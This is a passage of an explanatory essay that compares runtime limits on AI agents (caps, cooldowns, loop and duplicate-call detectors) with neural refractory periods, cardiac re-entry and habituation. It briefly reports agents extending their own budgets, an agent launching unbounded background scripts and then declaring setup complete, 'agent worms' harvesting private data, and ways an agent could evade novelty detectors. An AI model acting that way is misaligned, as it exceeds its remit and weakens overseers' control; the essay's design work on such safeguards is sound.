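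By default, a run may assign at most one agent. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more, and says that the cap of one "ensures linear progression." A linear chain can still go on forever if every run assigns one agent (m = 1). In practice, some runs will probably assign none, which brings the average, m, below one. If one run in five assigns none, m is at most 0.8 and the expected chain is at most five runs long.

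GitHub has separate caps on assigning an agent, assigning a bot and starting another workflow, each set to one by default. If a developer allowed a workflow to do all three, and each thing it started could do the same, the fan-out number could reach three with every cap at its default. Developers can also raise the caps, and the documentation's example raises the cap on agent assignments to three.

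When a workflow opens an issue or posts a comment through GitHub's standard bot account, doing so does not trigger other workflows, so the fan-out number along that route is zero and the route cannot create an endless loop.

Developers cannot switch off the delays, which are hardcoded at ten seconds between agent assignments and five seconds between starts of other workflows. GitHub says that assigning five agents takes about 40 seconds, which matches four ten-second waits. A run that makes only the one assignment allowed by default therefore seems to face no delay. If a developer raises the cap, the delay spreads out the load but doesn't change how many agents start.

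In a GitHub workflow, the agent's part of a run times out after 20 minutes by default, while other parts can take six hours. The timeout doesn't stop a chain of runs, since each new run gets its own 20 minutes. For this reason, GitHub lets developers set a time after which the workflow stops running, such as 48 hours. GitHub also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine (Copilot or Claude, for example), and developers can require a person's approval for sensitive steps.

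Developers can also limit how often each user triggers a workflow, to between one and ten runs per period. The period is an hour by default and three hours at most. Users with permission to write to the repository are exempt unless the developer removes the exemption. With the exemption in place, the limit mainly restrains outsiders, which makes sense for a public project where any stranger can open an issue. But in a small company where every programmer has write permission, it would not protect against a colleague's faulty script.

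GitHub's *Cost Management* rates manually started workflows as low-risk because relying on a human to start them makes them "naturally rate-limited." That limit is missing when an agent starts a workflow, so the cap of one and the five-second delay have to replace it.

GitHub explains the purpose of each control but gives no figures on how well it works, and such evidence is scarce for agents with real authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and IT systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but much less for those that change configurations or act without a person in the loop. It proposes that each level of autonomy have its own execution budget and independent checks.

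### A budget for one kind of action

One controlled experiment shows how a hard cap affects an agent's work, although the capped action, asking the user a question, is mild. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited how many questions customer-service agents could ask. They tested eight language models on 382 retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Another model played the user, starting with a vague request ("Find me milks & creams") and revealing details such as dietary needs only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

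The budget allowed one, two or three questions. A separate model classified each message, and once the budget was used up, the runtime refused further optional questions and the agent had to continue without the answers. Questions that the company's rules required, such as checking a customer's identity or confirming a purchase, did not count. This exemption matters for safety because, if required confirmations counted, an agent could be about to cancel someone's flight and have no questions left to confirm it.

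Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on users with a score that charges one unit for each question, plus up to two more if it is hard to read or not worth asking. Compared with unlimited questions, the results were:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Loss in task score (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
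| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With unlimited questions, the agents scored 49.4 on average, and the tightest budget, one question, preserved about 86% of that score. But agents that asked nothing scored about 35, so a budget of one question lost half of the improvement that came from asking questions. Whether fewer interruptions justify the lower score depends on how much users mind being interrupted. Questions beyond the third raised the score about half as much per unit of burden as the agents' questions did on average, which favours a cap of three for users who mind a good deal.

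Softer methods did much less. An instruction to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%, and a rule that weighed each question's expected value against its cost did not reduce it at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only a hard cap reliably controls how often an agent asks, which fits Ramp Labs' experience with agents that could approve their own budgets.

However, the agents did not learn from the cap which questions to ask. When Zhang and colleagues added a review step that checked each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the burden fell by another 13% with little loss in score. Review without the memory made things worse because it blocked good and bad questions alike.

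The best budget also varied with the model. In the telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the user's attention was given a moderate value, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. A single cap for all eight was too strict for some and too loose for others. The effect of a budget also depended on the type of task. In a separate test on research questions, where the user held up to 20 hidden clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the burden by only 16% and lowered the score by about three points.

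The users were simulated, and how readily they volunteered information affected the results. The agents asked fewer than three questions per session, which is far from runaway behaviour, so the experiment measures how much a cap hinders ordinary work, not how well it contains an emergency. The cap also applied only to questions, so an agent that had used them up could still search, buy and cancel without limit, but with less information about what the customer wanted.

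## Refractory periods: a forced pause after each action

The cooldown is the limit engineers place on agents that most closely matches a mechanism in living cells. Nerve and muscle cells have a refractory period after each impulse, caused by the same sodium channels that produce the impulse.

### How the pause works

A sodium channel inactivates within about a millisecond of opening, when part of the channel protein blocks the pore. Unlike a channel that is closed at rest, an inactivated one cannot open in response to another rise in voltage until the voltage has fallen back towards its resting level and the pore has cleared.

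During the absolute refractory period, which lasts one or two milliseconds in a typical nerve cell, too few sodium channels are ready for any stimulus, however strong, to start another impulse. The relative refractory period follows and lasts several milliseconds. Enough sodium channels have recovered by then to produce an impulse, but potassium channels that opened during the last one are still letting positive charge out, so only a stronger stimulus than usual can reach the threshold.

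The absolute period sets a ceiling on the firing rate. If it lasts t seconds, counted from the start of an impulse, the next impulse cannot start any sooner, so

maximum rate = 1/t

An absolute refractory period of one millisecond limits a nerve cell to at most 1,000 impulses a second, and one of two milliseconds limits it to 500. Most nerve cells fire far more slowly, because few stimuli are strong enough to trigger another impulse as soon as the absolute period ends. A stronger stimulus can trigger the next impulse sooner, so the cell fires faster, up to that limit. For example, a cell fires 200 times a second if a steady stimulus takes five milliseconds to trigger each new impulse, and 400 times a second if a stronger one takes 2.5 milliseconds.

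### Why heart muscle pauses for longer

In heart muscle, an inflow of calcium keeps the voltage high long after the impulse begins, and the sodium channels stay inactivated while it does. The refractory period lasts roughly a quarter of a second, so the heart can beat at most about four times a second, or 240 times a minute.

Skeletal muscles recover within a few milliseconds, but each twitch lasts tens of milliseconds. A nerve can therefore trigger the next twitch before the last has ended, and the twitches merge into a steady pull. A steady pull is useful for carrying a suitcase, but it would be fatal in the heart, which has to relax to refill with blood. Heart muscle stays refractory for most of its contraction, so it has largely relaxed before it can contract again.

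The long pause also ends each beat. Small channels connect neighbouring heart cells, so a cell that fires excites the cells around it. If the cells recovered at once, this positive feedback could continue indefinitely. Instead, the impulse spreads from the heart's natural pacemaker and leaves refractory cells behind it. As *Atrial Fibrillation* explains, a wave dies out when it has no more cells to excite. The muscle then stays quiet until the pacemaker fires again.

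### When an impulse can circle

The impulse can keep going if it travels around a loop and returns to its starting point after the cells there have recovered. Physiologists call this re-entry. Around 1900, Alfred Mayer cut rings from the bells of jellyfish and found that a single stimulus could set off pulsations "so regular and sustained as to recall the movement of clockwork" (quoted in *Electrophysiological Mechanisms of Gastrointestinal Arrhythmogenesis*). Cutting through the ring stopped the pulsations immediately, and shorter rings pulsed faster (Carmeliet, 2019, *Conduction in cardiac tissue. Historical reflections*).

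George Mines later produced the same effect in rings of heart muscle. Normally a stimulus sends waves both ways around a ring, and they cancel out when they collide. But if the tissue has recovered on only one side when the stimulus comes, a single wave starts and meets no opposing wave.

Whether that wave keeps going depends on timing. A trip around a loop of length L at speed v takes L/v seconds. If the refractory period is R, the wave finds recovered cells when L/v is greater than R, or

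L > v × R

The product v × R is called the wavelength, and it is the length of tissue that is refractory at any moment.

In muscle with a refractory period of 170 milliseconds, an impulse moving at the normal speed of 0.7 metres a second travels around a 2 cm loop in 29 milliseconds. It then meets cells that are still refractory and stops. To keep circling, it would need a loop longer than its wavelength, the 11.9 cm it covers in one refractory period. But strands of collagen, the main material of scars, can slow the impulse's forward progress by forcing it to zigzag through the muscle. *Profibrillatory Structural and Functional Properties of the Atrial-Pulmonary Junction* gives 0.03 metres a second as an example of the reduced speed. At that speed the impulse takes 667 milliseconds to travel around the same loop and can circle indefinitely. Its wavelength is now only 5.1 mm, about the circumference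 of a circle 1.6 mm across.

The refractory period was the same in both cases. A heart attack can also shorten it. *Modeling the Electrophysiological Properties of the Infarct Border Zone* reports that impulses travel slowly around the scar and are shorter while the damage is healing. Shorter impulses generally mean shorter refractory periods.

Experiments on conscious dogs support the rule. In *Length of excitation wave and susceptibility to reentrant atrial arrhythmias*, Rensma, Allessie and colleagues measured wavelengths of 14 to 18 cm in the upper chambers of the heart during normal rhythm. They could induce flutter, a fast but regular rhythm, only when the wavelength fell below 9.7 cm, and fibrillation, in which the rhythm breaks up completely, only below 7.8 cm. The wavelength predicted the type of disturbance correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 48% for the refractory period alone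 and 38% for speed alone. The rule is approximate. In *Arrhythmogenic influence of mutations in a myocyte-based computational model*, one simulated wave with a calculated length of 4.9 cm kept circling a 4.7 cm ring, probably because the simulation estimated the refractory period only roughly.

### The drugs that suppressed extra beats

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Since an extra beat can start a circulating wave, doctors in the 1980s had good reason to think that suppressing these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the idea with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.

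According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first looked for a drug and dose that suppressed each patient's extra beats, and found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these 1,727 were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

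A drug had already reduced the extra beats in every one of those patients, so a doctor who judged the treatment by counting those beats would have called it a success.

One proposed explanation uses the re-entry rule. Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, which makes cells harder to excite and so reduces extra beats. But the impulse also depends on those channels to travel, so blocking them slows conduction. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, report the suggestion that this made re-entry easier. In a calculation that Carmeliet describes, conduction slowed from 54 to 17 cm a second as excitability fell, before failing altogether. With a refractory period of 170 milliseconds, that would shorten the wavelength from 9.2 to 2.9 cm. The drugs may therefore have reduced the number of extra beats while making each one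 more likely to start a circulating wave.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Rensma and colleagues found that in healthy dogs a closely related drug, propafenone, slowed conduction but also lengthened the refractory period, so the wavelength hardly changed. In *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1997), Packer, Munger and colleagues list other possibilities, including longer "vulnerable windows", the periods when an extra beat can set off a one-way wave. Another explanation is that the drugs were most dangerous when the heart's blood supply failed again. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that they multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 after the type of heart attack that usually leaves more living muscle at risk, but by only 1.7 after the other type.

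In the dogs, d-sotalol lengthened the wavelength more than any other drug tested, because it extended the refractory period without slowing conduction. But in a later trial in people with weakened hearts after a heart attack, 5.0% of those given d-sotalol died, against 3.1% on placebo, and the investigators stopped early. Under the re-entry rule, the drug should have protected these patients. Lane and Tinker explain that delaying a cell's recovery can trigger new impulses, although they caution that the trial did not firmly establish that rhythm disturbances caused the deaths.

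The effects of these drugs differ with the condition of the patient's heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have overextended the 1989 findings to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study, and *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a good safety record in patients without detectable structural disease.

The number of actions a limit prevents is a poor measure of how well it works for AI agents. If a company puts a cooldown on customer emails, an agent might respond by addressing each email to ten customers. The number of emails falls by 90%, but each customer can now see nine other people's addresses. A fair test would randomly assign similar jobs to run with or without the cooldown, then count privacy breaches, wrong payments and unfinished work.

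### Seizures: a ceiling on each cell, but not on the brain

In an epileptic seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire too much and in sync. Each cell still has its refractory period, and most fire well below their maximum rate.

If a million cells can each fire up to 500 times a second but normally fire five times, together they normally produce five million impulses a second. If they excite one another until each fires 50 times a second, the total rises to 50 million, although every cell is still at a tenth of its maximum rate. Even when the total stays the same, cells that fire together affect the cells they connect to much more strongly than cells that fire at scattered moments.

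Inhibition, in which some nerve cells make others less likely to fire, normally keeps this activity under control. It can respond to the activity of a whole group, whereas a refractory period depends only on what one cell has just done.

Limits on individual cells still have some value. Phenytoin, a common epilepsy drug, prevents seizures in many patients by keeping sodium channels inactivated for longer, which mainly affects rapidly firing cells. But the usual cause of Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, is a mutation that weakens sodium channels particularly important to inhibitory cells, which restrain other cells. Drugs like phenytoin can make seizures worse in these patients, probably because they weaken the inhibitory cells further. A cooldown on every agent in a company could have a similar side effect if it slowed the agent that checks the others' work.

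A group of agents can also create problems that don't appear in any single agent. In a test network, Microsoft observed "agent worms", harmful messages that spread from agent to agent and collected private data on the way. Each agent could pass on such a message without exceeding its own limit.

### How a cooldown differs from a refractory period

**What starts the pause.** A nerve cell cannot fire without pausing afterward, because the impulse itself inactivates the channels. An agent's cooldown is a timer that a developer adds, and it is easy to start it at the wrong moment. If a ten-second timer starts when the agent sends a request that takes 30 seconds, the cooldown ends before the action does.

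It may be better for the pause to last about as long as the action takes, as it does in heart muscle, where the pause lasts about as long as the contraction. After an agent starts a server, the runtime could block further server requests until the new server appears in the account's list. The agent could then check which servers it already had before requesting more.

Most cooldowns resemble only the absolute refractory period, because the runtime refuses or delays every request until the time is up, however strong the reason for it. A developer could add something like the relative period, when a strong enough reason would get a request through. For example, the runtime could refuse all payments for one minute after each payment, then for the next nine minutes allow only those that a person approves.

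It is hard to decide what counts as a strong reason. A nerve cell responds to the size of an electric current, but a runtime receives text, and a model can describe every payment as urgent. In Ramp Labs' experiment, agents extended their own budgets more often when the prompt made extension the default, which is a reason not to let the agent decide. An alarm from a separate monitoring system would be better evidence, provided the agent cannot set it off.

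A nerve cell's refractory period covers every impulse it might send, but a cooldown on an agent's email tool doesn't limit email the agent sends from the command line. Applying the cooldown to every tool closes that gap, though it may also prevent the agent from cancelling a mistaken order until the wait is over. It would make sense to exempt actions that only read information or safely undo an earlier step.

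A pause limits an agent only if the agent cannot skip or shorten it. A nerve cell cannot fire during its absolute refractory period, but an agent may be able to choose its own pause. *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents that run for weeks, includes a setup in which the agent has a sleep tool and decides how long to wait. That is useful for scheduling, but it does not limit the agent, which can choose to wait one second.

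*Gubernaut* (2026) argues that regulation belongs in ordinary, deterministic code outside the model, because an input that manipulates the model could also manipulate any restraint that depends on it. Using a second language model as the guard creates the same problem. This argument supports keeping cooldowns in the runtime, but the paper's controller adjusts how an agent responds in conversation, so it provides no evidence about how well cooldowns work. GitHub already uses hardcoded delays between starting agents, which an agent cannot shorten.

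Even a pause enforced by the runtime may not slow activity that continues outside the agent loop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and unrestricted access to a server's command line. A researcher asked one agent, Ash, to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. A cooldown between tool calls could have delayed the start of those scripts, but not their later activity.

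### An agent stuck retrying

A nerve cell under a steady stimulus fires, recovers and fires again for as long as the stimulus lasts. An agent with a cooldown behaves much the same way when it keeps getting the same error. A ten-second wait between calls would have spread the ledger agent's 15,000 calls over about 42 hours, so the company could still have run up the whole bill over a long weekend.

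Some published software contains loops of this kind. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a program they wrote to search source code for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them, including 17 retry loops. Researchers confirmed the loops by reviewing the code, so the figures count places where an agent could keep running and don't measure how often this happens.

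LiteRAG, one of these projects, prompts a model for a plan and retries whenever it cannot read the answer or rejects the plan. It sets no limit on the number of attempts, and a cooldown would only space them out.

A slower loop can also cost more with each step. Hou and colleagues found that an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a corrective message to the conversation after each unusable answer and then tries again, so every retry sends more text. If the first call cost one cent, the second two cents and so on, ten calls would cost 55 cents, but 100 would cost $50.50. The cooldown limits the number of calls per hour but doesn't stop the cost of each call from growing.

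A pause can help with the underlying problem if it gives a new approach time to work. *ReflexGrad* (2025) describes an agent with a fast process that corrects its behaviour every few steps and a slower one that writes new plans. When a new plan scored low early on, the fast process pulled the agent back towards the approach that had failed. Suspending these corrections for five steps, while the agent kept acting, let the new plan run. The evidence comes from small pilot runs, but it suggests that for a stuck agent, pausing the process that keeps returning it to the same attempt may be more useful than pausing its actions.

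### Agents passing work in a circle

Suppose five agents handle a customer complaint in turn, each taking two minutes, and the fifth sends it back to the first for revision. If no agent ever declares the complaint resolved, it can circulate forever. Giving each agent a one-minute cooldown after it hands the complaint on doesn't slow the loop, because the other four agents spend eight minutes on the complaint before it returns.

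This is the re-entry condition in another form. With n agents that each take s minutes, the work returns before the cooldown c has ended only if

(n − 1) × s < c

So the cooldown would have to exceed eight minutes to have any effect. Even then, the result depends on what the runtime does with requests that arrive during the cooldown. An impulse that reaches a refractory heart cell is lost, which does no harm because the pacemaker soon sends another. A runtime often queues the early request instead. With a 15-minute cooldown, the complaint would then still go around, but in 17 minutes instead of ten.

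The runtime could discard early work instead, as the heart does, but then it might lose a complaint that had come back for a good reason. Discarding also stops the cycle only if the complaint returns before the cooldown ends. A nine-minute cooldown would work, since the complaint returns after eight minutes. If the company then added a rate limit that slowed each agent to three minutes, the complaint would return after 12 and continue to circulate. The rate limit would make the cooldown ineffective, just as slower conduction may have made re-entry easier in the drug trial.

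Shapira and colleagues deliberately created a small loop between two agents, Ash and Flux. A researcher told them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. According to the study's web page, the agents continued for about an hour on 8 February 2026, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Another version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says the exchange lasted more than a week and the owner ended it. The web page links to the logs, which makes the shorter figure more credible. In either case, a brief cooldown on each agent would still have allowed a long conversation at a modest pace.

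Hou and colleagues stress that a limit has to cover the whole repeating path. A cap on the steps an agent takes per turn, for example, does not limit how many turns it gets. One solution is to attach the count to the work. Internet packets carry a number that each router reduces by one, and the router that brings it to zero discards the packet. If the runtime allowed each complaint ten handoffs and then sent it to a person, the five agents could complete two rounds at any speed. The runtime would have to keep the count itself and copy it to any new task created from the complaint. Otherwise, an agent could restart the count by resubmitting the complaint in new words.

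## Habituation: responding less to what repeats

Habituation is selective, unlike a refractory period, which blocks every stimulus. Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway may wake at every train in the first week and sleep through them by the third, yet still wake when the doorbell rings. A similarly selective limit on an agent that keeps making the same call would stop the repetition and leave the agent free to do other things.

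### What counts as habituation

In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine characteristics of habituation that experiments on vertebrates had repeatedly shown. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some habituation lasts for hours, days or weeks. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, the revision mostly confirmed the original list, although researchers still disagree about the theory behind it.

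In habituation, the response to a repeated stimulus declines and then levels off. *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues, 2024) describes this basic characteristic and others, five of which matter for the design of limits. If the stimulus stops for long enough, the response recovers at least partly, so the trains may wake the new tenant again after a fortnight away. Frequent stimuli cause a faster or deeper decline than rare ones, and also a faster recovery. Strong stimuli cause a slower or shallower decline, and very strong ones, such as a fire alarm, may cause none. The decline is partly specific to the stimulus, so the tenant still notices the doorbell. Finally, a different stimulus can restore the response to the old one (dishabituation), so the tenant may notice the next train after a car crashes outside.

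A response can also weaken because muscles are tired or a sense organ has become less sensitive, and neither is learning. Lecture slides from Florida State University give two tests for telling these causes from habituation. One is to try a different stimulus, since a person too tired to react to the train would not react to the doorbell either. The other is dishabituation, since a crash outside would not restore the response if the muscle were tired or the ear less sensitive. *The mechanism of dishabituation* (2014) similarly separates habituation from refractory periods, because a change of stimulus can interrupt habituation but not a refractory period.

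In that study, 24 students listened to tones while researchers measured how much their fingers sweated. The response shrank over ten identical tones and grew when the pitch changed for the eleventh. The twelfth tone returned to the original pitch, and the response was larger than it had been to the tenth.

Repetition can also make a response grow, which is called sensitization. In Groves and Thompson's dual-process theory, habituation and sensitization operate at the same time, and behaviour is their sum. A novel event would then add arousal without undoing the habituation. In the tone experiment, however, the correlations between the rise in students' arousal and the return of their response were only about 0.2 and not statistically significant. With only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so the result weakens the theory but does not refute it.

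The two explanations lead to different rules for a runtime. If novelty cancels habituation, the runtime would clear the count for the repeated call when something new happens. If novelty adds arousal, it would loosen every limit for a while, which is riskier.

### Models of habituation in a single cell

Some single-celled organisms habituate, so habituation does not require a brain. Eckert and colleagues used mathematical models to work out what kind of chemistry would be enough to produce it. They began with two simple circuits in which a stimulus triggers a response and a "memory" molecule suppresses that response. The memory molecule is built up by the response in one circuit, through negative feedback, and directly by the stimulus in the other.

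Both circuits' responses declined and later recovered, but the researchers found no settings that made either circuit sensitive to frequency. Linking two circuits in series produced that sensitivity. All four linked designs they tried showed the seven characteristics that involve only one stimulus.

The linked circuits work because one memory fades much more slowly than the other. In the main model, the fast memory halves in about 18 time units and the slow one in about 470. With a stimulus every 25 units, the response took 25 stimuli to level off and 2,063 units to recover. With a stimulus every 15 units, it took 14 stimuli to level off and 1,549 units to recover. Tripling the strength of the stimulus raised the number of stimuli needed to level off from 14 to 40. The circuit also habituates faster the second time, because some of the slow memory remains when the stimuli resume.

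The models show that ordinary cell chemistry could habituate in this way, but not that any particular cell does, because a computer search picked the settings that gave the right sensitivity to frequency and strength. At other settings the same circuits produced sensitization, and the search filtered those results out. For designing limits on agents, a larger gap is that the models contain only one kind of stimulus, so they can't show specificity or dishabituation, which are much of habituation's appeal here.

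In *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* (eLife), Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues studied what an organism gains from habituating. Their model has a receptor that detects a signal, a fast readout that serves as the response, and a slow store that builds up with the readout and suppresses the receptor. When they removed the store, or let the readout suppress the receptor directly, the model did not habituate.

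They then calculated how much the readout reveals about the strength of the signal, a quantity called mutual information. At some settings of the model, it rose as the response fell. A weaker response can be more informative for the same reason that turning down a microphone can help when it makes every loud sound the same roar. The increase in information was largest when habituation was moderate and smaller when suppression was too strong, just as a microphone turned down too far loses the sound.

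To compare the model with a real brain, Nicoletti and colleagues recorded about 55,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva while it repeatedly saw a looming shape. From a visual area, they selected the 2,400 or so neurons that followed the stimulus most closely. The model's activity declined in much the same pattern as the activity of these neurons. But the researchers had set the model to operate near the peak of information gain and its activity to decline by a similar amount, so the match does not show that the fish's brain maximises information.

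### Why language models tend to repeat themselves

Language models often do the opposite, because earlier actions stay in the context and can make the same action more likely. Models learn to predict how a text continues, and a text that has repeated itself several times often repeats again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) cites research on induction heads, components inside a model that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came after it.

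In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency with a game in which ten buttons give different rewards. They showed Google's Gemma2 models made-up histories of random presses in which the last press was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

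The larger model instead kept to the best button it had already tried, and in 50 presses it left about a third of the buttons untested. When the researchers had it work through a standard method for choosing, it worked out the right button 87% of the time but pressed it in only 21% of those cases. So an agent may correctly work out that it should try something else and then not do it.

For histories with up to ten repeats, training the smallest model on rewards from the game reduced its choices of the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. But its bias toward that button remained high after long runs of repeats.

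These models are small and old by current standards. *Agents of Chaos* reports that newer models have overcome self-reinforcing loops in many cases, though reasoning models loop in new ways. Two papers from early 2026 suggest that the problem persists in agents. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* finds that models imitate their own earlier responses, and that they do so more in the same situation when the context is longer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted runs in which an agent made exactly the same call for three or more turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its runs and another in 28.9%.

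Copying probably explains only part of the looping. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents whose runtime periodically condensed their memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. Task length and the amount of computation needed predicted loops fairly well, while the agent's usual habits predicted them no better than chance. Some models mostly repeated actions to check a result they still had. Others repeated them to recover information lost when their memory was condensed, which is sensible.

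### Blocking duplicate calls

If the model does not respond less to repetition, the runtime can respond less instead. The stimulus is then each call the model makes, and the runtime stops executing a call that the model repeats too often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method. The runtime turns the tool's name and arguments into a short code called a hash, so that identical calls get identical codes, and breaks the loop when a code has appeared k times. The guide also gives a formula that counts only repeats within the last W actions. It detects a loop if, for some earlier action i and later action j,

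hash(action_i) = hash(action_j) and j − i ≤ W

As written, this reacts to the second identical call, so a programming agent that runs its tests, fixes a bug and runs them again would trigger it.

Real agents use more lenient rules. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that keeps the codes of its last 20 calls and catches stuck loops within three repetitions. The software in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive identical calls, inserting a reminder after five and ending the run after eight if they keep failing in the same way. This rule allows the agent that alternates between tests and edits to continue, but it also misses an agent that switches endlessly between two useless calls.

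Reminders seem to help some agents. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that runs genetic-sequencing software. Its runtime sent 14 reminders over six sessions. The agent stopped looping after 12 of them and continued to its cap on calls after the other two. It is hard to tell how many of the 12 loops would have ended anyway without comparing them to similar loops that received no reminder. The paper's controlled test does not settle this, because it replaced the model with a script written to stop when reminded.

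Blocking repeated calls prevents their outside effects but may leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *DeLoop* (2026) tested a blocker that refuses a repeated call and returns its earlier result. The model, Qwen3-8B, still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Each of those proposals used up a pass through the agent loop. Training the model on the actions that had eventually got it out of its own repetitive loops reduced the figure to 13.6%. Training is closer to habituation, which changes the animal itself.

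Whether an agent repeats a failed action also depends on what the runtime puts in the context after the failure. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* found that models tended to repeat a move they had just seen fail, and that telling them not to did not solve the problem. Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure removed most of the effect, which fits the copying explanation because the description leaves no call to copy. Deleting the attempt and starting again did not work, perhaps because the model was given the original prompt again and made the same choice.

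### Stopping an agent whose output is no longer new

An agent can be stuck without repeating an output exactly. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proposes scoring how new each message is. Banu compares endless loops to cancer, and the rule that ends them to the death of cells that stop receiving growth signals. Because repetition triggers the rule, habituation is at least as close a comparison.

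The score uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For message t, it is

score_t = α · ½(1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1})) + (1 − α) · (1 − exp(−H/H₀))

The first part measures how far the message's embedding, e_t, is from the previous message's embedding. Their cosine, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second part uses the message's perplexity, H, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the message from the conversation so far. H₀ is a typical value of H. The weight α is one half by default.

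A message with a similarity of 0.4 to the previous one and typical perplexity gets 0.3 on the first part and 0.63 on the second, for an overall score of about 0.47. A near-copy with a similarity of 0.98 and a tenth of the typical perplexity gets an overall score of about 0.05.

The runtime averages the scores of the last k messages and stops the agent if the average falls below a threshold, unless the agent has signalled that it has finished or has handed the task to the user. Before stopping the agent, the runtime can try a new prompt or a change of strategy. This resembles dishabituation, except that the aim is a new response instead of the return of an old one. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) provides some indirect support for this approach, but it reports only an association between noise in an agent's perceptions and fewer repeated action sequences in a puzzle.

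In Banu's benchmarks, the detector could tell a stuck agent from one that was settling on an answer only when the embeddings captured meaning well. With poor embeddings, the first part of the score was effectively noise, and a detector with a single signal did better. Even with good embeddings, a simple check for repeated messages caught exact loops better. Banu also notes that an agent can evade the detector by producing varied but mediocre work.

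The formula has another weakness, because it compares each message only with the one before. In one of Banu's examples, two agents keep exchanging "Thank you" and "You're welcome". If those two messages have a similarity of 0.6, the first part of the score stays at 0.2 and the total can never fall below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would never end the exchange. Comparing each message with the last several would fix this.

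### Polling a slow job

Suppose an agent starts a job that takes 40 minutes and checks once a minute whether it has finished. Every call is identical, and every answer except the last is "running." A rule that allows three identical calls would block the agent after three minutes. A rule that answers repeated calls with the earlier result would be worse, because the agent would keep receiving "running" after the job had ended. Returning the earlier result helps an agent that has lost it from memory, but not one that is waiting for it to change.

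*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines duplicate steps as highly similar calls with no real change in state. It exempts tests that an agent reruns to check its work and commands whose results vary with time. This exemption works if somebody has marked which tools it covers, but an agent could still use an exempt tool to check a job 50 times a second.

Recovery and sensitivity to frequency suggest a rule that needs no exemption. The runtime keeps a count for each distinct call, adds one each time the agent makes it, and lets the count fade by half every h minutes. If the agent makes the call every T minutes, the count approaches

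1/(1 − 2^(−T/h))

With h set to one minute, a check every minute never pushes the count above two, but a check every ten seconds would push it to about nine. If the runtime blocks a call when its count reaches five, it never blocks an agent that checks once a minute, but it blocks one that checks every ten seconds at the seventh call.

Real habituation also recovers faster after frequent stimuli, but there is little reason to copy that, because an agent that bombarded a server with requests should not regain access sooner than one that checked it occasionally. The rest of the rule is close to a token bucket with a separate bucket for each distinct call, so an engineer could have designed it without biology. Where the software allows it, it is simpler to have the runtime wake the agent when the job is done.

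### Retrying with trivial changes

An agent that fails to open "report.csv" may try "./report.csv", which is the same file, and then add a setting that has no effect. These three calls have different hashes, so a hash comparison doesn't show that they are related. In the software from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, any changed argument ends the streak, so this agent would never receive a reminder. The ledger agent's 15,000 calls would have triggered such a rule only if consecutive calls were identical.

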